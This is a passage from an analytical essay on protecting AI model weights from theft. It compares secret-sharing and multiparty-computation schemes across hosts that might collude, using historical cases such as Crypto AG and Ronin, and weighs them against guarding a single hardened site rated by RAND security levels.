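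His sister had moved much of the remaining money to addresses she controlled, and the police detained her too. The team said she moved the money to protect it. It isn't publicly known who took the first $125 million. In 2024 a Singapore court awarded about $2.2 million to the Fantom Foundation, whose blockchain had relied on Multichain, after Multichain didn't defend the case.

Anyone who controls a cloud account can usually copy the disks of all its servers, so a single login could have met the threshold, however high it was, even if the protocol worked as designed. A single police raid could also have met it.

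### How the connections came to light

The table shows how long each connection lasted before the public learned of it. For Ronin, the period starts when Sky Mavis gained the fifth signature.

| Case | Start | Early public warning | Exposure | Time hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crypto AG | 1970 | 1994, Swiss television | 2020, leaked histories | 50 years |
| Dual_EC in RSA's software | 2004 | 2007, two researchers | 2013, leaked documents | 9 years |
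| Juniper's replaced Q | 2012 | None known | 2015, internal code review | 3 years |
| ANOM | 2018 | 2021, anonymous blog | 2021, police announcement | Under 3 years |
| Ronin | 2021 | None known | 2022, missing money | 4 months |
| Multichain | Apparently 2020 | 2023, stalled transfers | 2023, missing money | 3 years |

In most of these cases, the connection existed before the customers bought the product, so a model's owner should investigate its hosts most thoroughly before it sends out the first share. It also has to keep checking afterward, because the decisive change at Ronin and Juniper came months or years after launch.

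Some customers stayed even when they had strong suspicions. Argentina suspected its Crypto AG machines after losing the Falklands War in 1982. The company's scientific adviser, who secretly worked with the NSA, told the Argentines that the Americans had probably cracked a different, outdated device, and Argentina kept buying. Miller also reports that at least six countries cancelled or suspended contracts after the Bühler affair, but Iran, which had arrested Bühler, resumed purchases almost immediately. An owner with no replacement hosts might be as easy to reassure.

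The problems at Ronin and Multichain came to light soon after somebody took the money, because customers could no longer withdraw it. Pooling model weights would be harder to notice, like the secret reading of messages at Crypto AG, because nothing goes missing. If a model's value falls 13-fold a year, a copy discovered after three years has lost more than 99.9% of its value, so the thieves have already had nearly all the benefit.

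### Whether the cases imply a rate of failure

These cases show that hidden connections can last for years, but not how common they are, because undiscovered cases are missing. There is reason to think that such cases exist. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) says that Swiss officials told GPDel in 2007 that many makers of encryption devices built weaknesses into the devices they sold to some customers, at the prompting of American and allied intelligence agencies. The public knows the names of only a few of these makers. One is Omnisec, a second Swiss company, which sold weakened devices to Swiss government agencies and the bank UBS. Swiss television exposed it in November 2020, two years after it closed.

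Some of the evidence has also disappeared. A CIA officer who posed as a historian removed incriminating papers from the office of Crypto AG's founder. GPDel found that, as recently as 2011 to 2014, Swiss intelligence had destroyed correspondence with foreign services that it should have kept.

Systems that worked as promised are also missing from these cases, because they don't make news. Since 2010 ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain name system, has kept that system's main signing key in devices that it can unlock only when at least three of seven outside volunteers are present. No misuse of the key has come to light, which is some evidence that the arrangement works, but somebody could have misused the key without being caught.

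Very different rates of secret joint control could produce the same number of publicly known cases. Suppose that 100 systems rely on separate parties and that 10 of them are secretly under joint control. If each of the 10 has a 5% chance of exposure per year, about four would be expected to be exposed within ten years. If 40 are under joint control and each has a 1% chance of exposure per year, the expected number is also about four.

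Hidden control can stay secret for decades, as it did at Crypto AG for 50 years. If the chance of exposure had been 50% each year, the chance of the secret lasting that long would have been less than one in a quadrillion. With a 2% chance of exposure each year, it would have been 36%.

Cryptocurrency operators are also poor stand-ins for large cloud providers. A game company ran four of Ronin's validators, and Multichain's servers were in one man's account. Amazon and Microsoft have separate security teams, outside auditors and far more to lose, so they are less likely to leave every key within one person's reach. But the hackers known as Storm-0558 still obtained a Microsoft key, and the companies in PRISM kept government access secret for years. Government agencies were behind Crypto AG, Dual_EC and ANOM, so a host's size and reputation offer less reassurance about governments than about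 careless administrators.

To estimate the rate better, auditors would have to choose systems at random, before anyone suspected them, and find out who could access the keys. As with the 60 intrusions in the earlier example, 60 clean results would suggest a rate below 5%, but only if the auditors could recognise a hidden connection. The Swiss police could not recognise one even with an insider's accusation to guide them.

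## Choosing shares when some hosts are likely to fall together

An owner that knows how its hosts are connected can take this into account when dividing the weights among them. A plain threshold such as "any two of five" treats two hosts in the same building the same as two with nothing in common. Scafuro and Verber, in *A New Paradigm for Server-Aided MPC*, describe a client, Bob, who splits his data among Google, IBM and Red Hat and accepts that two of the three may be corrupt. IBM has owned Red Hat since 2019, so Bob has only two independent hosts.

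In *Full Design of Dependable Third Party Services* (2002), Cachin, Kursawe and Poritz wrote that thresholds suit independent failures but not failures that an attacker causes, for which they recommended adversary structures.

### Listing the sets

An adversary structure lists every set of hosts that one attacker might control together. An attacker who might control hosts A, B and C might also control only A and B, so the owner can leave out any set contained in a larger one on the list. For a plain three-of-five scheme, the list is all ten pairs of hosts.

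In 1997 Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer worked out which lists MPC can withstand even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation*, by Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer, summarises the results, which depend on two conditions. A list satisfies Q2 if no two of its sets together include all the hosts, and Q3 if no three do. If the list contains every set up to a certain size, Q2 means that fewer than half the hosts can be corrupt, and Q3 means fewer than a third can be.

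| What the attacker does | What the protocol relies on | Condition for security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the hosts' data | No computational assumptions | Q2 |
| Also sends false messages | No computational assumptions | Q3 |
| Also sends false messages | A broadcast channel and a tiny chance of error | Q2 |
| Either | Computational assumptions, and the protocol may stop without an answer | No single set includes every host |

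A broadcast channel guarantees that all hosts receive the same message from a sender. Without one, a dishonest host can send different messages to two others, and a fourth host can't always work out who lied. Hosts can build such a channel by signing their messages, but digital signatures are usually secure only under computational assumptions.

The last row is the weakest condition, because one honest host is enough. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Acharya, Hazay and colleagues combine it with the stronger kind of protection. Their protocols withstand collusion by any set short of all the hosts while the cryptography holds, and by the listed sets even if somebody breaks it. They prove that this is possible exactly when the list satisfies Q2. Owners of model weights probably need protection against broken cryptography less than hospitals do, because a model loses most of its value long before a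 medical record does.

The first three rows also assume that the hosts get no outside help. If the owner supplies the Beaver triples, the hosts can protect the weights against all but one of them without computational assumptions, but the owner then has to keep delivering triples for as long as the model runs.

### Five hosts

Suppose an owner has five hosts and thinks that those sharing a country, a chip maker or a landlord might fall together.

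| Host | Country | Chip maker | Landlord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | United States | NVIDIA | L1 |
| B | United States | NVIDIA | L2 |
| C | United States | AMD | L2 |
| D | Germany | NVIDIA | L3 |
| E | Switzerland | AMD | L3 |

Three countries, two chip makers and three landlords give eight sets. Four of them lie inside larger ones, such as landlord L2's hosts B and C, which are both American. The list therefore has four entries:

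- A, B and C (the United States)
- A, B and D (NVIDIA)
- C and E (AMD)
- D and E (landlord L3)

No threshold works for these five hosts if they run one of the honest-majority protocols described earlier. The American government could compel three of them, so rebuilding the weights must require at least four shares, but those protocols allow a threshold of at most three.

A more elaborate scheme wouldn't help either, because the list fails Q2 in two ways. The NVIDIA hosts and the AMD hosts together include every host. So do the American hosts and landlord L3's hosts, although the list wouldn't fail Q2 if it grouped hosts only by country or only by landlord.

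The owner can fix both failures by moving host E to a new landlord, L4, and to Intel's chips. The list then shrinks to three sets: the American hosts (A, B and C), the NVIDIA hosts (A, B and D), and E alone. Q2 holds because no two of these sets cover all five hosts: the first and second leave out E, the first and third leave out D, and the second and third leave out C.

Q3 still fails, because the three sets together include all five hosts. To satisfy it, the owner would have to make sure that no three hosts shared anything, since that group and the other two hosts, each counted as its own set, would include all five. Q3 would also fail if two separate pairs each shared something, because the pairs and the remaining host would include all five.

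### Why two values are too few

The two chip makers broke Q2 because every host uses one or the other, so their two sets include all the hosts. Three chip makers would break Q3 in the same way. This applies to any attribute and any number of hosts. An owner therefore needs at least three values of every attribute for Q2 and at least four for Q3, and even then has to check combinations across attributes, such as a country and a landlord.

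If all the hosts have the same value for one listed attribute, a single set includes them all, and no way of splitting the weights can help. Nearly all AI servers depend on TSMC and Linux, so an owner that listed either dependence would probably find that no scheme met the conditions. The owner can leave these dependences off the list, but that doesn't remove the risks.

The list also doesn't record probabilities. A flaw that would very probably compromise two hosts gets the same entry as one that might conceivably compromise them, so the owner has to decide how unlikely an event must be before leaving it off the list.

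### Which host gets which share

Replicated sharing turns any such list into a scheme. In *Efficient General-Adversary Multi-Party Computation*, Hirt and Tschudi use a version in which the owner makes one share for each of the largest sets on the list and gives it to every host outside that set. An attacker who controls the set therefore lacks that share.

For the repaired list, the owner splits a weight of 7 into three random-looking numbers that add up to 7 modulo 100, such as 62, 31 and 14.

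| Set that might fall | Share it must not get | Hosts that receive that share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 62 | D, E |
| A, B, D | 31 | C, E |
| E | 14 | A, B, C, D |

The American government could order A, B and C to hand over 31 and 14, but it would still lack 62, which could be anything. Hosts A and B store one number per weight, and the other three store two each. For a trillion-weight model, that is 8 terabytes each at A and B, 16 terabytes at each of the others and 64 terabytes in total.

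The hosts need Q2 to multiply the weight by the input. They split the input into three shares in the same way, so the multiplication produces nine smaller products, and some host has to know both numbers in each. Only host E has both the weight's 62 and the input's second share. One set of hosts must not get the first number, another must not get the second, and only E is outside both sets. If those two sets together included every host, no host could compute that product. When Q2 holds, each host adds up the products assigned to it and splits the result into new shares for the others.

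Q3 has a similar explanation. Suppose the holders of a share disagree about its value, with some reporting 62 and the rest 63. If each camp fits within a listed set, either camp could be lying and nobody can tell which. But those two sets and the set that never received the share would then include every host, which Q3 rules out.

Hosts A and B are unnecessary in the repaired example, because C, D and E each hold two of the three shares, as in the common three-host design, and together can compute all nine products. Fitzi and colleagues use the same fact in a proof, where three well-chosen hosts can do the whole computation when a suitable list has only three sets. C, D and E are in different countries, with different chips and different landlords, so the owner could drop A and B without losing any protection against the listed sets, which is useful when acceptable hosts are hard to find.

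### How the cost grows

The storage needed for replicated sharing grows quickly as the list gets longer. Even a plain three-of-five scheme, with ten pairs on its list, would produce ten shares and put six at each host, whereas Shamir's scheme needs one per host. Hirt and Tschudi expect a list for 25 hosts to have about a million sets. If a typical host were outside half of them, it would store 500,000 numbers per weight, or 4 million terabytes for a trillion weights.

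Communication also grows with the number of sets. Before Hirt and Tschudi's work in 2013, the data sent per multiplication by the best general protocols against active attackers grew with the cube of that number. They reduced this to the square for protocols that never make an error, and to direct proportion for protocols with a tiny chance of error. For a million sets, that lowers the factor from 10^18 to 10^12 or 10^6. But a trillion-weight model that uses every weight needs about a trillion multiplications per token, so even a factor of 10^6 would be far too large.

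No protocol can avoid this growth for every list. Fitzi and colleagues proved that for some lists the work must grow faster than any fixed power of the number of hosts. Lists based on countries and suppliers are often much simpler because a short rule can replace them.

### Thresholds inside thresholds

Suppose an owner has nine hosts, three in each of three countries. In each country, one host has NVIDIA chips, one has AMD chips and one has Intel chips. The owner uses Shamir's scheme to split each weight into three country shares, any two of which can rebuild the weight. The owner then splits each country share the same way among that country's three hosts, so that any two of them can rebuild the share. Rebuilding the weight therefore takes two hosts in each of two countries.

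A government that seized all three hosts in its country would get one country share. If it also exploited a flaw in NVIDIA's driver, it would gain one host in each of the other countries, which is too few to recover either of their shares. The scheme stays secure with those five hosts compromised, while a plain threshold in the same kind of protocol could tolerate at most four. Each host stores one number per weight, or 8 terabytes in total. Replicated sharing for the same rule would use a list of 27 sets and give each host 12 numbers per weight, or 96 terabytes.

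Giving some hosts more votes than others can't produce this rule. Suppose the American hosts are U1 to U3, the German ones G1 to G3 and the Swiss ones S1 to S3. U1, U2, G1 and G2 may rebuild the weights, and so may U2, U3, S1 and S2, so each group would need enough votes. The same hosts, counting U2 twice, can also form one group of U1, U2, U3, G1 and S1 and another of U2, G2 and S2. The combined votes are unchanged, so at least one of the new groups would have enough, but the rule allows neither to rebuild the weights. Cachin and colleagues note more generally that adversary structures cover more cases than any weighted threshold.

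*Distributed Protocols with Threshold and General Trust Assumptions* (Alpos, 2023) describes an earlier design by Cachin with 16 servers in four locations, running four operating systems. The design withstands the loss of every server in one location plus every server running one operating system, seven in total, where a plain threshold would allow five. This gain applies only to protocols that need Q3, because under Q2 a plain threshold for 16 servers would already withstand the loss of any seven.

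Nested rules are practical to write down and check. One rule for 16 servers in *Consensus Beyond Thresholds* (Alpos and Cachin, 2020) fits in a short file, although 792 different minimal groups of servers satisfy it. Such rules caused no significant slowdown in tests with up to 40 servers agreeing on the order of transactions. Alpos later tested general rules for secret sharing and joint signatures, which are far simpler jobs than running a language model. For MPC, *Multiparty computation unconditionally secure against Q^2 adversary structures* gives protocols whose complexity grows with the size of a compact algebraic description of the rule, rather than with the length of a full list of groups.

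In *Monotone Erasure Codes*, Bammert, Cimatti and colleagues (2026) describe a newer method for spreading a file over servers with as little duplication as possible, while still letting any approved group recover it. Their best results are for nested rules like the one above. But groups outside the rule may also be able to recover the file, so an owner could use the method for an encrypted backup of the weights but not for the shares themselves.

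The nine-host scheme would be as slow as any other that spans several countries, and the owner would have to find a host for each combination of country and chip maker.

### What a bribe can still do

These schemes protect against the connections that the owner has listed, but a buyer can also bribe hosts that have no connection to each other. In the repaired five-host scheme, D and E have no country, chip maker or landlord in common, but together they hold all three shares. C and D also hold all three between them, as does E with any other host. Five of the ten pairs can therefore rebuild the weights, while a plain three-of-five scheme would withstand every pair. At the earlier price of $6 million per administrator, the buyer would pay $12 million for two administrators instead of $18 million for three.

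The owner can't solve this by adding the pair D and E to the list. The list already contains the set A, B and C, and the two sets together would include all five hosts, which breaks Q2. If a five-host scheme withstands a set of three under Q2, it can't withstand the remaining pair. The nine-host scheme has a similar tradeoff. It withstands some groups of five but fails against 27 of the 126 groups of four, while a plain five-of-nine scheme would withstand all 126.

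Penalties have to allow for these smaller groups. Lin and colleagues show that the lowest total penalty that deters every coalition can be found by linear programming. For a leak worth $290 million, the repaired five-host scheme needs expected penalties of $290 million for E and $145 million each for C and D, a total of $580 million. A and B need none, because any coalition that needs A or B in order to leak also includes E. A plain three-of-five scheme would need about $483 million. Dropping A and B would reduce the total to $435 million, but a buyer would still have to bribe only two hosts.

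With five hosts, the owner does better to change the placement so that no three share a country, chip maker or landlord. In the repaired example, it could do this by moving C to Canada and switching D to Google's chips. A plain three-of-five scheme would then withstand the fall of any listed set or the bribery of any two hosts, but a buyer who bribed administrators at three hosts would still get the weights.

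## Splitting the weights compared with guarding them in one place

An owner that can't find a safe set of hosts can keep the whole model at one heavily guarded site. This avoids the slowness of MPC and the need to trust several companies, but a single theft gives the thief the whole model. Which design is safer depends on how well the owner can protect one site, how often separate hosts fail together, and where else complete copies exist.

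### What RAND's levels demand

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed more than 30 experts about protecting model weights. It listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the last. A level 1 site can probably stop amateurs, and a level 2 site can stop professional hackers who make only a moderate effort. The table gives some requirements for the higher levels.

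| | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers it should stop | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Leading state hackers in most of their ordinary operations | The most capable states, in most top-priority operations |
| Where the weights are | A few central locations, on dedicated machines | Physically separate systems, inside TEEs where possible | A network with no outside connections, or special tamper-proof devices |
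| Example limit on outgoing data | 1% of the weights' size per year, for staff who run their own code | 5% per year over all connections, enforced by hardware | 50 gigabytes per month from the isolated network |
| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Security staff | 24 people or 5% of the company, whichever is more | About 100 people | The same, plus a team searching for unknown flaws |

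Some of the suggested limits are inconsistent with each other. For level 3, RAND also suggests letting up to 50 researchers each take out 1 gigabyte a month. An intruder with all 50 accounts could take out a one-terabyte model in 20 months. Compressing the model to 1.15 bits per weight, as Brown and colleagues did with a small model, would cut the time to three months. RAND recommends a large safety margin for this reason, but the experts it interviewed disagreed sharply about whether such limits work.

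Hosts cannot share computation and stay within the level 4 limit. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so the limit would be 3.5 gigabytes a year. In the projection by Das and colleagues, hosts running a model of that size exchange 58 gigabytes for every token, more than 16 years' allowance. An owner that splits the weights therefore has to give up one of the main defences against copying.

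In 2024 RAND considered level 5 impossible to reach with existing technology. It proposed serving customers from a sealed device that holds the weights and answers prompts but can't output the weights, though it knew of no working example. Such a device would do much of what splitting is meant to do, because even the site's whole staff acting together couldn't copy the model.

### Where developers stand

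On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still vulnerable to state-backed hackers. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies "at or just below security level 3", according to the Reuters summary in The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Reuters couldn't confirm the report. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, as saying that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

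According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. But Anthropic's own risk report from August doesn't contradict the overall picture. Faisal writes that the report put sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown flaws, outside the scope of the company's current safeguards, and that it said no frontier developer, including Anthropic, currently meets that standard. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* also places frontier companies at roughly level 3.

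Developers are trying to improve their security. RAND says a level 4 security team should include at least ten people with direct experience of state-level hacking, and Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that AI companies have been recruiting from US intelligence agencies. A taskforce described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* is working on a standard for level 5, and Nevo proposes a national programme to reach that level in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Some of the work, such as redesigning data centres, could take years.

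Even excellent security may not keep out a determined state. On the same day as the report about the AI companies, the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI.

### What splitting changes for each attacker

The next table compares splitting the weights among outside hosts with keeping them at a site the owner runs. It assumes the owner keeps a complete copy for research in both cases.

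| Attacker | What splitting adds | What it leaves unchanged | What it worsens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside criminals | A break-in at one host yields only random-looking numbers | The owner's copy, and distillation from public answers | More servers and new MPC code in which to find flaws |
| One insider | A host's employee can't steal the model alone | The owner's own staff can still reach the full copy | More people have access to something worth selling |
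| A host's management | It needs partners at other companies | The owner's managers can still copy the model | At the owner's site, there would be no outside managers to worry about |
| A foreign state | It has to break into, bribe or compel several hosts | It can still attack the owner | The owner may have placed shares under that state's laws |
| The home state | It can't get enough shares secretly if too few hosts are within its reach | It can order the owner to hand over the model | If enough hosts are within its reach, it can order them to keep the handover secret |

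Splitting looks much better when the alternative is to give a complete copy to an outside host. Suppose each person who can copy the weights has a 0.1% chance of stealing them in a given year. RAND suggests a limit of 20 such people at level 3, which gives a 2% chance that at least one of them steals the weights that year. If the owner and one outside host each have 20 such people, the chance is about 4%.

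If two hosts, each with 20 people, hold shares instead, the chance of a thief at both is only about 0.04%. The total therefore falls back to roughly 2%, nearly all of it from the owner's staff. But the owner would face the same 2% if it served the model from its own site.

RAND points out that states develop hacking tools once and reuse them, so each further attack costs far less than developing the tools. Breaking into two hosts with the same driver might therefore cost a foreign state hardly more than breaking into one.

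A state may also want the owner's research methods, which could help a rival build the next model. Splitting the weights does not protect these methods. They are spread over source code, documents and employees' memories, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes, and a short conversation can reveal some of them.

The home state is a problem for guarded sites too. RAND expects companies to need help from the national-security community to reach level 5. Rosen likewise wants the government to give companies classified threat assessments and specialist help. An owner that accepts this help is better protected against foreign spies, but the agencies providing it also learn how the site works.

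### The break-even point

Let q be the yearly probability that thieves steal the whole model from one hardened site. Splitting the model between two ordinary hosts is safer only if the yearly probability of losing both shares is below q. If each host has a 5% yearly risk (p) and a tenth of break-ins have a cause that also opens the other host (β), the earlier formula puts that probability at 0.70%. The hardened site is therefore safer if q is below 0.70%, which is about a seventh of the risk at either ordinary host.

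Dividing the formula by p gives the ratio between the joint risk and the risk at one host:

β + (1 − β)²p.

This can't fall below β, however good the hosts are. Splitting the weights between two hosts is therefore at most ten times as safe as using one of them if β is 0.1, and less than twice as safe if β is 0.5. The table gives the break-even value of q for other inputs.

| β | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 20% |
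| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.25% | 4.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.70% | 5.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.50% | 2.6% | 11% |

The break-even value depends strongly on p, but a more capable attacker raises both p and q. If they rise roughly in proportion, β matters more to the choice between the designs.

Against a leading state, p might be 50%. With β at 0.1, the state would get both shares about 25% of the time. RAND defines a level 4 site only as one that can "likely thwart" most ordinary operations by such attackers, which doesn't guarantee that q is below 25%. Two mediocre hosts could therefore be safer than one very good site, but only if they have little in common.

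Replacing the shares every month lowers the joint risk only from 0.70% to about 0.52%. The risk can't go below 0.5%, because a shared flaw opens both hosts at once. An intruder who stays inside a host also gets each new share as it arrives.

Flaws in MPC code can cancel this gain. With the same inputs, there is an 8.6% chance per year that thieves break into exactly one of the two hosts. Suppose 5% of these thieves can use a flaw like BitForge to learn the whole secret from that host. This raises the break-even value by 0.43 percentage points, from 0.70% to 1.13%.

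A guarded model may also need more than one site. If an owner serves a popular model from ten hardened sites, each with a 0.2% yearly risk, q for the whole system is about 2%. But splitting the weights isn't a realistic alternative in that case, because shared computation is far too slow for a popular model.

### The owner's own copy

Researchers need the complete weights for further training, testing and studying how the model works. Let r be the yearly probability that somebody steals this copy. If the hardened site or the hosts fail independently of it, the chance of losing the model in some way is

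1 − (1 − r)(1 − x),

where x is q for the hardened site and the joint risk for the hosts. The table assumes q = 2% and a joint risk of 0.70%, so splitting starts with a large advantage.

| Risk to the owner's copy, r | Total with one hardened site | Total with split weights | Reduction from splitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.0% | 0.7% | 65% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 43% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 18% |
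| 10% | 11.8% | 10.6% | 10% |

At r = 5%, the owner could get the same benefit by keeping one hardened site and reducing r to about 3.7%. RAND notes more generally that extra copies with weaker protection can undo otherwise comprehensive security. The reported standing of Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that r is well above 1% when the attacker is a foreign state, though no one has published an estimate.

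The table even makes splitting look better than it is if the owner can serve customers from the site that already holds its research copy. Suppose the risk there is 5%, and opening the site to customers' prompts raises it to 5.5%. Using outside hosts would avoid that increase but add the hosts' joint risk, for a total of 5.7%. With this setup, splitting is safer only if serving customers from the research site adds more risk than the hosts do.

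So r determines how much the choice of design matters, and β and q determine which design is better. An owner that can't delete its copy should usually spend its next dollar on protecting that copy.

### What the money could buy instead

If the model is worth $10 billion, lowering the yearly risk of theft from 2% to 0.70% saves an expected $130 million a year. MPC takes at least 1,000 times as long as ordinary computing, according to Das and colleagues. If its cost rises in proportion, $130 million pays for work that would normally cost at most $130,000, while Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion on computing every quarter.

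For the same money, an owner could hire the security team RAND describes for level 4. At $500,000 per person, 100 people would cost $50 million a year, leaving $80 million for the building and equipment. Nobody knows whether this would reduce q from 2% to 0.70%, but much of the spending would also reduce r, which splitting the weights can't do.

Hardening could also slow development, according to Rosen, because it would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and restricting employees' access. If such rules wasted 1% of a $40 billion annual computing budget, they would cost the developer $400 million a year. That estimate is probably too high, since much of the computing serves customers and wouldn't be affected. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that hurt productivity. Splitting the weights doesn't avoid these losses, because the owner's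 researchers still work with a complete copy.

### Designs in between

The cheapest compromise is to encrypt the model and split only the key. This suits an owner mainly worried about stolen disks and dishonest administrators, but q still matters because the whole model is decrypted wherever it runs.

An owner could also split its stored copies and serve the model from one secure site. Hosts that only store shares don't need chips, fast links or MPC code. They can be on different continents and keep their shares on drives that aren't connected to any network. Because the hosts never compute on the shares, each share needs one byte per weight instead of eight, so a trillion-weight model takes up 1 terabyte per host.

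If an owner has five complete backups, each with a 0.5% chance of theft per year, the chance that at least one is stolen in a year is about 2.5%. Replacing them with a single pair of shares would reduce this to 0.70% with the earlier inputs, and probably further if the drives are offline. However, the backup can't be recovered if either host loses its share.

Encrypting the backup and splitting the key would be simpler still, but full-size random shares keep the model secret even if somebody breaks the encryption. That protection may now be worth the extra storage. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though a joint statement with other US officials said the risk wasn't immediate and widespread.

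Running MPC inside TEEs protects each share from the host's own staff. Suppose this reduces p from 5% to 2%. If the hosts use different makes of TEE and β stays at 0.1, the joint risk falls from 0.70% to 0.23%. If they use the same make and β rises to 0.3, it falls only to 0.62%. The model still runs as slowly as with MPC alone, so this design makes sense only for an owner that has already accepted the delay.

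The remaining option is to use shared computation only for certain models. Small models are the easiest case, since systems already run models with 110 million weights in seconds. A large model might also be suitable if it handles only a few hundred questions a year and its users can wait overnight for answers. Danger alone doesn't justify shared computation, because the owner could instead put a dangerous model on an isolated network and require its few users to come to the site.

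### When each design makes sense

Guarding the weights at one site is the better choice for a developer that trains its own models, studies them every day and sells answers to millions of people. The developer needs a complete copy even if it also splits the weights, and it can improve that copy's security without persuading other companies to change theirs. Splitting would leave the complete copy exposed, add several companies that might collude, and make the product too slow to sell.

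Splitting makes most sense when nobody should hold the complete model, including the organisation that trained it. For example, health agencies in two countries might commission a small model for studying dangerous viruses, with neither trusting the other to keep it. They could split the weights and delete every complete copy once training ends. r would then fall to zero, apart from the risk that someone had already copied the model. With the earlier inputs, the yearly risk of theft would be 0.70%, compared with 5% if one agency held the whole model. Each agency could also refuse to take part in a computation, so neither could use the model without the other's consent.
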